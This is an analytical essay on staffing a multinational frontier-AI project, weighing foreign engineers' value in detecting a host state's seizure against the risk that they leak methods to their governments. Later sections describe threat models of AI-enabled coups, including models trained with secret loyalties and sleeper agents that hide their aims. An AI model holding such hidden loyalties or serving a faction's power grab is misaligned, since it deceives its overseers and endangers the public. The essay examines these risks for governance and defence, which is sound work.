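# Multinational staffing of a joint AI project: protection against seizure and leaks to member states

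## How staff can guard a joint project and also leak from it

Private companies currently build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems. Several researchers have proposed that governments build it together instead, partly so that no single country controls it alone. Choosing staff for such a project involves a trade-off, because people who know enough to guard it also know enough to leak its secrets. For example, a Dutch engineer might maintain the software that trains the project's models, at a data center in the United States that nine governments own together. If the American managers began copying a finished model to a military site, or locked the other governments' staff out of the control systems, the engineer might well notice, and could warn the Dutch government or refuse to keep working. The engineer could also use the same knowledge to help a Dutch laboratory build a rival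 model. An engineer who knew too little to help that laboratory would probably not have recognized the copying for what it was.

### Joint projects, seizure and breakout

A joint project is a development program that several governments, called member states, own and oversee. The host state is the member state where the main facilities are. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, uses nearly the same definition of a joint project. In that note, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

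Mixed staffing means filling technical and operating posts with nationals of several member states. Foreign delegates on the governing board and foreign support staff, such as cooks, do not count. A project also sets an access level, which is how much of the technology a partner's staff may see, from nothing to the full design. If that level is low, even a foreign engineer may know little.

Seizure happens when one state or faction takes sole control of the project and its products. Breakout is seizure by the host state, for example by expelling the foreign staff and running the facility alone. The host can seize the project most easily because its own police and soldiers can reach the buildings. Forethought discusses the possibility of such a breakout, with the United States taking full control of the data centers once AGI exists. A faction could be much smaller than a state. *AI-enabled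 coups*, an assessment of how a small group could use advanced AI to take power, identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try, even in established democracies.

How much this matters depends on how powerful the product is. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that AGI might quickly lead to systems far beyond human ability, and that the project holding them could then become a world government in practice. Forethought calls this speculative, but if it is even roughly right, whoever seizes the project could gain the power of a world government.

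A leak occurs when the project's knowledge reaches a program outside it, lawfully or not. That program may belong to a state that never joined, or it may be a national program, meaning a member state's own effort to build the same technology outside the joint project. The receiving program gets a copy of part of what the project has, and the project loses none of it. This differs from a seizure, in which the other members lose control of the project altogether.

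### How foreign staff could hinder a seizure

Preparing a seizure requires someone to act on the project's machines, by changing who holds the administrator passwords, copying the model, diverting computing power to a training run hidden from the other members, or retraining the model to obey one government. People who work with those systems every day know what ordinary activity looks like, so they are better placed than a visiting inspector to notice anything unusual. But they see only what their posts let them see, and a host that wanted to prepare quietly would move the work to a building or night shift staffed only by its own nationals. Foreign staff are therefore useful as watchers mainly in posts that the preparations cannot bypass.

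Staff who notice an attempted seizure can help stop it only if the news reaches someone who can act on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists what staff in a centralized American project would need for this: protected reporting channels, emergency protocols, formal ways to dissent and better protection for whistleblowers. A foreign employee of a joint project can also turn to their home government, which has its own stake in the project and which the host cannot simply order to keep quiet. Forethought argues that a project with several governments in charge is safer because, if one of them grows more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. They can do so only if they learn in time what that government is doing.

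The Dutch engineer can also refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, because soldiers have to fight and civil servants have to carry out orders. A data center also depends on its staff. Refusing is perhaps a little easier for the Dutch engineer than for an American colleague, who will hear appeals to patriotism and has no other country to go home to. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes letting technical staff trigger an emergency pause, so that a refusal could stop the work and not just remove one worker from it.

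Refusal hurts the host only if it needs the people who refuse. Suppose a third of the engineers who keep a long training run going are foreign, and all of them walk out on the day of the breakout. The host then has to find replacements who understand a system they did not build, and in the weeks this takes, the other members can cut off chip supplies or apply diplomatic pressure. Forethought counts access to foreign talent among the reasons for the United States to join a joint project, and lists a ban on working for American AI projects among the threats that partner countries could make. Both points rest on the plausible assumption that foreign engineers are hard to replace. That assumption is weakest once the model is finished, when a seizure would be most dangerous. Running a model takes fewer people than creating one, and a sufficiently capable model could do some of the absent engineers'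 work itself.

These mechanisms require different numbers of people. A handful of well-placed foreign engineers can notice a seizure and report it. Making the facility hard to run without them takes many more, spread across essential jobs, and each of them learns something their own government could use. Foreign staff can also deter a seizure without a walkout, because a host that expects eight governments to hear of its plan within a day has less reason to start.

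### Four ways for knowledge to leave

In the most ordinary kind of leak, an engineer finishes a contract, goes home, and takes a job in a national program, all without doing anything wrong. The British scientists who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that built the first atomic bombs, took what they had learned home with them. A joint project can impose a waiting period or forbid certain jobs, but it cannot make people forget, and enforcement would fall largely to the engineer's home government, which benefits if the rules are broken.

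Other staff report to their government while the project still employs them. This makes the rules hard to design, because the project wants some of these reports. If the host begins an unannounced training run, mixed staffing should result in someone warning their government. But if that person also explains what the run is for and which new method it uses, the warning is also a technical leak. A government that needs to judge whether the warning is serious will ask for those technical details.

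Staff who spy for a state outside the project are a separate problem from staff who leak to benefit a member state. Toner (2026) testified to the United States Senate that insider threats and computer intrusions are among the ways for Chinese companies to acquire American AI technology, but cautioned that Chinese engineers are also "genuinely innovative" and that theft does not explain all their progress. An all-American staff would also contain people whom a spy service could recruit, but mixed staffing gives a foreign intelligence service more people to approach and more national vetting systems to slip through. Forethought lists harder information security among the drawbacks of a project with more actors than one government.

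Contractors can know how the project's technology works without being on its staff. They supply chips, build and maintain data centers, or develop the AI itself. In Forethought's proposal, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. Such a company has employees from many countries, its own suppliers and other customers. If the project's rules on nationality and access cover only direct employees, they may miss most of the people who know how the technology works. Relying on contractors also weakens the protection against seizure, because a member state with engineers in the project may have nobody inside the company that trains the models.

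### What can leak

Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished AI model. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. A thief who obtains the weights and has enough computers can run the model at once, but may not have the skill to build its successor. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills a terabyte, which is far too much to memorize. The weights therefore have to leave through a cable or on a storage device, and engineers can put barriers on both routes.

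Algorithmic insight, by contrast, is knowledge of how to train or run AI models better. People can carry it in their heads, and some of it takes a minute to explain. It can escape through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see. RAND judges insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across so many people and places, but it does not consider the task hopeless. Summarizing the same research, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) notes that protection against the most capable states could require isolated sites, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication.

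The rule that keeps a Dutch engineer from describing a training method to the Dutch government may also keep the engineer from reporting a seizure. A separate emergency line for warnings might ease this problem. But somebody would have to decide what counts as a warning, and a host planning to seize the project would want to control that decision.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. An experienced engineer may sense early in a training run that it is going wrong and know which of several dozen settings to change first. Engineers can convey little of this skill in a message home, but they take it with them when they return. An engineer who lawfully returns home is therefore a more complete source than a spy with stolen papers.

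A former employee of the joint project can reveal which approaches failed in very few words. Suppose a laboratory faces ten equally promising methods, exactly one of which works, and tries them one at a time. On average it will find the right one after five and a half trials. If the former employee names seven of the failures, the average falls to two. When each trial ties up an expensive data center for a month, this saves the laboratory three and a half months on average. The leak is also hard to detect, because the laboratory has copied nothing and has only avoided some mistakes.

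### Where AI stands in December 2026

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models, and Chinese companies are their main competitors. Europe is well behind. When the European Union offered €10 billion in July toward seven very large AI data centers, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that Mistral, the best-known French developer, had not kept pace with OpenAI or China's DeepSeek.

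No joint frontier project is running yet. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on December 2, 2026. The French presidency announced it in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI is to combine public computing power with private money in a shared laboratory. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), the laboratory will be non-profit and has €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives a total of more than €1 billion and says the laboratory will start in the second quarter of 2027 and work on frontier models.

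That is a small sum for the purpose, since Forethought projects that on current trends the single largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. It is also unclear whether EFAI will be a fully joint project, because the seven governments have not yet settled what each will commit, according to Paperjam's *IA*. Other international efforts aim at supervision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. There are also proposals to build frontier AI jointly, such as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a plan for "bridge powers" to share training and research.

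The staffing problem depends heavily on which countries are members. If the United States were the host, it would start with most of the valuable knowledge and most of the power to break out. Its partners would have strong reasons both to place engineers inside and to learn from them. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, complained at the Paris meeting that the United States and China had begun over the past year to "restrict access to advanced technologies". A leak between EFAI's seven members, none of which leads the field, would probably do less harm, at least until the laboratory discovers something that the American companies do not know.

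### Three positions on staffing

Supporters of a single-nation staff would give the technical work to citizens of one state because they fear that leaked AI secrets could arm a rival. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* expresses this fear when it predicts that China's leading AGI laboratories will in effect be in San Francisco and London. Supporters of mixed staffing accept that foreign engineers will take some knowledge home, but think this is worth accepting to have people inside who can notice and obstruct a seizure. A third group would share control but not technical knowledge, giving partners votes, ownership or the means to shut the system down while keeping their nationals away from the methods. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) comes close to this, with partners deciding a few major questions and the United States running the rest. So does *Open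 Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, which combines shared ownership with vetting of technical staff and legal obstacles to expropriation.

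## The case for a single-nation staff

Supporters of a single-nation staff can accept that a Dutch engineer might notice a breakout, but they object to the added risk of leaks. They reason that a project well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful, and that the methods keeping it ahead are easier to steal than the finished model. In their view, each government that joins adds people who owe loyalty elsewhere and could leak those methods, and a leak can't be undone.

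### Why a leak might count decisively

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He was writing about American companies and Chinese spies, not joint projects, so the point about added governments extends his argument.

The argument starts from the length of a country's lead. A country that is one to two years ahead could spend an extra six months on safety research at the most dangerous stage, when AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself. It could also pause to deal with any new weapon those systems had made possible. If the lead were only one or two months, Aschenbrenner expected an arms race with "no room at all to get safety right". The argument assumes that the leading project would use its lead to be careful, which is not guaranteed. *Safety Features for a Centralized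 AGI Project* notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress. An AI project that wrongly believes a rival is close may also hurry, even if it is far ahead.

The lead consists largely of methods. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods improve computing efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result needs roughly a third as much computing each year. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of methods would gain about as much as from a data center ten times larger. In the same essay, he estimated that American export controls on chips raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a single year's worth of leaked methods would cancel the effect of the controls. Methods also need guarding earlier than weights, because the discoveries that a future model depends on come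 years before the model.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is Enrico Fermi's 1940 finding that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. Leo Szilard pressed for the result to stay secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same property wrongly, had no published figure to check it against, and concluded that graphite would not work, so the German program turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner says this "ultimately doomed" the program, which is a strong claim, since it also had far less money and industry behind it than the American one. The example does show that a valuable secret can be as small as a single measurement, although Fermi and Szilard were both immigrants.

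Involving more governments means more people who might leak secrets. Suppose fifty people know a valuable method, and each has a one percent chance of passing it on during the project. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. If half of them are replaced by people sent by other governments, each with a five percent chance of leaking, the total rises to about 78 percent. These percentages are invented, but because one leak is enough to expose the method, a fairly small group of riskier people can account for most of the risk. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the atomic bomb, came to the Manhattan Project with the British team. Even a leak that goes only to an ally gives rivals another place to steal from.

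A leak is also permanent, even if the project finds and punishes the person responsible. The same is true of a stolen model, which is why *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends preparing for crisis diplomacy with whoever ends up holding the weights. Supporters of a single-nation staff see breakout as different, because the other members could still put pressure on the host afterward.

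In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report based on a year of research and more than a hundred interviews, Harris and Harris (2025) predict that superintelligence will give whoever controls it a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. If they are right, a successful seizure is as irreversible as a leak, which weakens the contrast between the two risks. American control does not trouble them, because they want the technology "built by, secured in, and controlled from America". They worry instead about a small group inside the project, and would guard against it with a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also relies on domestic checks, chiefly a civilian board of technical experts with powers set by Congress. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each major step. An American might find such checks sufficient,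 but a Dutch minister who fears the American government as a whole has little reason to.

### What has happened since 2024

Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say with confidence whether the prediction came true. In April 2025, Harris and Harris advised readers to assume that China already knew every algorithmic secret of the American laboratories. They based this advice on interviews, many of them anonymous, and had no specific information about which Chinese companies had received the secrets.

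Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead of China if they kept their secrets. After the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cited expert estimates that the lead was only seven to ten months. The gap between public models has narrowed since then. Leaks could explain this, but so could good research in China. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside the country. Harris and Harris themselves credit DeepSeek with three fairly simple techniques that together raised its computing efficiency more than tenfold, and DeepSeek published them.

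The DeepSeek case supports the claim that a few simple ideas can be very valuable. It also suggests that the damage from a leak is limited, because the leak saves a rival only the time it would have needed to find the idea itself. For some methods, that may be a few weeks.

Security at the companies has changed more clearly. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that they did almost no background checks and that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from American intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher,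 2026) argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to them alone.

An arrest in October 2026 strengthened the argument. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues reported in the Washington Post (*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, 2026) that the FBI had arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly planting a recording device in its headquarters. But the engineer is not charged with foreign espionage, and the government has not said whether any state was involved, according to a passage of the Post's story in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

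### How a secured project would vet and monitor its staff

Vetting means investigating people before giving them access. Investigators go through criminal and financial records, may interview friends and relatives, and sometimes use a polygraph. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* explains that this can take months or even years. Investigators look for past wrongdoing and for anything that someone could use as leverage, such as debts or family abroad. The American guidelines for security clearances include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability among the factors to weigh.

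Monitoring continues after hiring. AI Frontiers reports that after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013, the agency began to require two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks, watched for unusual behavior and commissioned independent audits. A project can also divide up its knowledge so that few people know a complete method. Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps a few dozen people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough, few enough for a project to watch closely. Some trading firms offer a hopeful precedent, since they keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could destroy their advantage.

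Harris and Harris would go well beyond the usual clearance process. They want investigators to ask applicants detailed questions about where their relatives live and where they have traveled, and to check the answers against other sources. Staff would hand over personal phones and laptops for review, and the project would monitor their communications. They consider the ordinary Top Secret process too slow and too narrow, because it leaves out foreign-language sources and much commercially available data. They propose private background checks with government certification, and an executive order allowing laboratories to hire and dismiss people based on the results. They would also move research to remote sites that are harder to spy on.

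*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes security measures that concern facilities more than people, such as data centers with no connection to outside networks. It contains no vetting scheme and takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development. Because a saboteur could misuse the emergency pause, the paper would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. It would also place a treaty verification team outside the core project, with lighter clearances, so that foreign partners could help develop ways to check compliance without seeing how the models work.

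Strict security makes it harder to attract talent, as its supporters admit. Harris and Harris describe a direct trade-off between security and the depth of technical skill. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup rather than work in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect model weights, replied in the same article that the harshest rules need apply only to small groups, because most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full model's weights. That approach protects weights better than methods, which researchers have to discuss in order to improve. Aschenbrenner accepted a slowdown, arguing that a country is better off keeping nine-tenths of its pace than losing everything it discovers.

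Even good vetting can only estimate what someone will do later. If it worked badly and each of the fifty people in the earlier example had a five percent chance of leaking the method, there would be about a 92 percent chance of it getting out before any other government had joined. The case against mixed staffing is therefore strongest for a project that has closed its other leaks. If China has penetrated American laboratories as thoroughly as Harris and Harris believe, foreign engineers would add little to what it learns until security improves, although their own governments might still learn a lot.

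### How national is a national staff?

The main reply is that even a single-nation project would employ people from many countries. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. An unnamed senior researcher at an American laboratory told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of its researchers were foreign-born, though this is one person's estimate.

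The most detailed figures come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth to a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, sampled the conference's authors in 2019 and 2022 and used the country where each had earned a first degree as a stand-in for country of origin. The Economist applied the method to 600 papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. The table covers only authors working at American institutions. The 2019 breakdown comes from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, and the 2022 total comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

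| Conference year | First degree in the United States | First degree in China | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31% | 27% | 58% |
| 2022 | not given separately | not given separately | 75% |
| 2025 | about 35% | about 35% | about 70% |

About two-thirds of these researchers in 2025 had no American first degree, and as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. If the leading laboratories are at all similar, a project that hired only people with American first degrees would lose most of its candidates. The main purpose of that rule would be to exclude people from China, the country seen as the greatest threat, whereas a joint project among allies would be adding Dutch or British staff. All of Europe supplied only 11 percent of the American total in 2019.

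In these figures, a researcher born in China who took a first degree in California counts as American, and MacroPolo (2019) acknowledged that such measures are imperfect. Conference authors may also differ from the people who build frontier models, because American companies now publish little, while Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion. The Economist found that 15 percent of the 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but that list includes marketing and design staff. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China. The true share could be anywhere in that range, depending on the team.

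Most established researchers who came from China have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. But the ten were unusually influential, and one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Newer graduates also seem more willing to return. The Economist found that, among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had gone back rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

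### Nationality, origin and loyalty

The conference figures measure country of origin, meaning where someone grew up or studied, so they do not show how many of these researchers have since become American citizens. Export rules mostly go by nationality and immigration status, which are legal categories. A project trying to prevent leaks needs to know about loyalty, meaning what a person would do when two governments want different things, but nobody can measure that directly.

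In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own employees, many of whom are foreign nationals. According to Just Security, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls 18 days later. The order showed that the government was willing to cut foreign employees off from their own company's best models overnight, though it is limited evidence about staffing because customers caused most of the difficulty.

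Nationality is also a poor guide to who might leak. The Saudi engineer at OpenAI had a green card, and American export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so those rules would not have kept the engineer out. Harris and Harris describe Chinese officials threatening the careers, medical care or freedom of relatives in China to make people abroad hand over information. They say this happens to some American citizens too. A passport check would therefore miss part of the danger they describe, though being a target of such pressure does not make anyone disloyal.

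For this reason the more careful proposals do not exclude people merely for being foreign, so in practice a single-nation staff means people from many countries who answer to one government. Harris and Harris want to expand Limited Access Authorizations, which let American national laboratories hire people from abroad for restricted work. Just Security recommends looking at each person's contacts and conduct, with light checks for most employees and the strictest checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. It would keep some exclusions, such as barring Chinese nationals from certain weapons-related tests. Simon (2026), writing mainly about Chinese students and researchers, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and prefers safeguards limited to sensitive fields.

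Under this definition, part of the original argument still holds, because a secondee, someone a government sends to the project temporarily, answers to another government by design. An immigrant engineer has usually built a life in the host state, has a career to lose there, and would betray that state by meeting a foreign government's demands. A Dutch secondee has a Dutch employer, expects to go home, and may have instructions to report to the Dutch government. Under some American export rules, employers screen employees for regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their officials. If a project applied the same test to its own member states, nearly every secondee would fail it.

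A secondee is in some ways less of a risk than an immigrant. The project knows which government sent a Dutch engineer, for example, and can choose the engineer's post accordingly, while an immigrant under secret pressure from a foreign government has good reason to hide that pressure. The Dutch government would also want to keep the project's methods from China, and would have to answer to the other members if its employee sold them. A secondee is probably more likely than an immigrant to pass knowledge to a member state, but not obviously more likely to pass it to a rival. How much a leak to a member state matters depends on whether the members mind each other having the technology, and on how well each of them protects what it learns.

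## The case for mixed staffing despite leaks

Supporters of mixed staffing accept some leaks because they think it would be worse for one government or faction to gain sole control of very advanced AI. A leak lets another program catch up by months or years, whereas a government or faction with sole control might never have to give it up. Supporters also doubt that every leak does harm, especially one that reaches only a partner in the project.

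### Forethought's proposal has votes but no staffing rules

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's proposal, compares a joint project with one that the American government runs alone. He thinks a joint project would limit the power of any one country more tightly, which would lower the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. It would also have more legitimacy and would probably share its benefits more widely. It might have a longer lead, because several countries would pool their resources. But he also expects more bureaucracy and, with more actors involved, harder information security. The comparison includes nothing else on leaks and no estimate of their size. MacAskill tentatively favors the joint project.

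If the alternative is private companies, MacAskill expects a joint project to be safer from theft, because governments would be more involved. Today's companies also leak, so whether a joint project leaks too much depends partly on what it replaces.

MacAskill would start with nine founding members. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would join the United States because the five already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip industry depends on them. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries that agree not to train frontier models would get 10 percent, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except that companies would have no vote.

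Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, that share would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could make major decisions alone too if it did not need the consent of five other founders.

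The model for this is Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a similar bargain, in which the United States began with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. Forethought thinks copying this arrangement would be unusually feasible and still much less risky than an American project.

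The major decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, and what limits to place on the model's instructions (for example, to keep it from being loyal to one country or person), but not hiring. The draft treaty reserves no posts for any member's citizens, and presumably a simple majority could decide who may work where, so the United States could decide it alone. A government might then have a seat on the board and a say over deployment, but none of its citizens on the project's staff.

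MacAskill's proposal discusses staff mainly as talent to attract or withhold, but one remark bears on leaks. He expects a joint project to make the best American researchers more willing to put up with arduous security measures. If so, adding governments would make it easier to apply strict security to some of the staff.

MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. The first is that each government will insist on checks because it fears the others. The second is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. Suppose, for illustration, that one leader in ten has such ambitions, independently of the rest. The chance that at least five of nine leaders have them is then less than one in a thousand. But the median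 leader decides only when each leader has an equal vote. With 52 percent of the votes, the American president decides every ordinary question, and the risk on those questions returns to one in ten.

Votes also constrain the host only if it respects them. If it does not, MacAskill relies on kill switches for the data centers and on splitting the encrypted weights among the founders. But the Dutch prime minister would still need to find out when to use a kill switch, and an engineer inside the data center is the obvious person to report that. Mixed staffing would fill this gap in the proposal.

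Keeping allies out also carries risks. Forethought lists threats that excluded democracies might make, including building their own AGI program, racing with fewer precautions, and selling model weights to China. Many of these threats look far-fetched today, but MacAskill argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it.

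### How sole access could let a small group take power

The risk of leaks has to be weighed against the risk that a few people use AI to seize power, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, breaking into computers and planning strategy. They estimated that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies. If those copies obey only a few people, those people have an enormous workforce and no employees who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

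Such a group could have the AI design autonomous weapons and build them quickly in secret. It could also hack robots and drones that the armed forces already use. It might not need to control the whole military, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A less violent group could use the AI to plan political strategy and find weak points in the constitution that nobody else had noticed.

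According to *AI-enabled coups*, executives or officials could demand sole access on grounds of security, which can make the demand look respectable. This is a problem for supporters of a single-nation staff, because the secrecy they recommend would also leave fewer people able to see what the leadership is doing.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would rather avoid a single central project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They want several branches of government, and ideally allied nations, to oversee any such project that governments do create. They would divide development among different teams, have more than one person review every piece of code, and ensure that a significant number of employees know what the models can do and how people are using them. They also want security that protects against even the most senior insiders.

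The advice does not cover the nationality of these employees. But dividing the work protects a project only if the teams would not all follow the same order. Five American teams that answer to one president might well all follow it, whereas a team on loan from Japan could turn to its own government for support if it refused. The advice also includes keeping people in control of separate stages of development even after AI could do the whole job. Any mixed staff would need this, because a foreign engineer whom the host can replace with AI has little power to obstruct anything.

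### What partners' engineers would have to see

A host could also seize a project without expelling anyone, by training the model to serve the host's government while appearing to follow the project's rules. *AI-enabled coups* calls this a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to a successor it helps build. Researchers have already built small-scale examples, known as sleeper agents, which hide their aims until they can act on them.

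The other governments would see nothing wrong, because their delegates would keep voting and the data centers would run normally. To find the loyalty before the model acted on it, somebody would have to examine how the host had made the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want auditors to have full access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its full change history. Creating a secret loyalty may take very specific techniques, which are much easier to spot in the code and data than in the model's behavior.

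To do this inspection, a Dutch engineer would have to read code that also contains the methods most useful to a Dutch national program. The need for inspection is probably the strongest argument for giving foreign staff real technical knowledge. It would be stronger if inspection were reliable, but a secret loyalty could be very hard to detect, and even a team that had seen everything might miss it.

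Each additional person who might leak raises the overall chance of a leak, and the same is true of warnings. Suppose fifty people could notice a hidden training run. Using invented percentages, if all of them are American and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 40 percent. If five of the fifty are instead foreign engineers, each with a 20 percent chance of reporting it, the overall chance rises to about 79 percent. The gain disappears if the host can keep those five people away from the run.

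### The objection under the Intelsat report

In March 2025, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the leak problem in response to Hadshar and MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, published days earlier. The commenter, who admitted to having only searched the text for keywords, asked how a multilateral project would affect security and the spread of the technology. Preventing that spread seemed "hard, if not impossible" to the commenter, who thought this could defeat the case for such a project by itself. The paper had left the question to future work. The commenter predicted that the issue would be one of the main objections and asked for an added paragraph or two on why the model was still worth considering.

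Hadshar, who evidently wrote the later reply, agreed that diffusion was an important issue but thought some of it might be good because it would reduce the concentration of power, so it was not clear that a project should simply try to prevent it. Hadshar credited "Will" with the point that countries inside the project would lose their incentive to develop frontier AI themselves, and perhaps to publish it for anyone to use.

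Hadshar also suggested ways to limit diffusion. A project could admit few members and require its contractors to have strong security. Members could promise not to allow frontier development on their territory without such security, and their governments could help provide it. Intelsat shared all its technical information, but an AGI project could withhold some. These measures cover companies, governments and files, but not what a member's engineers learn at work, which is the hardest part of the objection to answer.

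### Whether leaked knowledge limits power

The claim that diffusion limits power is most plausible when the knowledge goes to other members. If the partners' laboratories are two years behind when the host breaks out, the host has about two years to exploit its position before somebody else builds something similar. If returning engineers have already cut the gap to eight months, the host has only a third as long, so it has less to gain from trying.

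The partners would need computers as well as knowledge. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* put the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent in 2025, against 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. A European laboratory that knew every method would still struggle with a fifteenth of America's computing. Forethought's proposal would help by placing half of the project's computing on the territory of the other founders. After an American breakout, those founders would still have the machines, and mixed staffing would provide the engineers they needed to train a frontier model on them.

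This insurance might come too late. *AI-enabled coups* warns that once AI surpasses people at AI research, the leading project could advance much faster than its rivals. A rival eight months behind might then be unable to catch up.

A project also cannot choose what leaks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar sort AI capabilities by how widely a project should share them. Strategic planning should go to many people, including representatives of foreign governments. Cyber capabilities should go first to those who defend critical systems, and military ones should not spread widely at all. A project can make these distinctions when it gives others access to finished models, but not when an engineer takes home a better training method, because the same method may improve both AI that gives political advice and AI that designs weapons. If a hostile state also obtained the method, that would add a danger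 without doing much to restrain the host. So the claim that some diffusion is good supports deliberate sharing better than it supports tolerating leaks. Hadshar left open how a joint project could spread the beneficial capabilities while restricting the dangerous ones.

The claim is also in tension with Forethought's aims. MacAskill wants the joint project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. Every national program that learns the methods makes a pause riskier. The project can have both the monopoly and the insurance only if its members know how to build a rival but don't build one.

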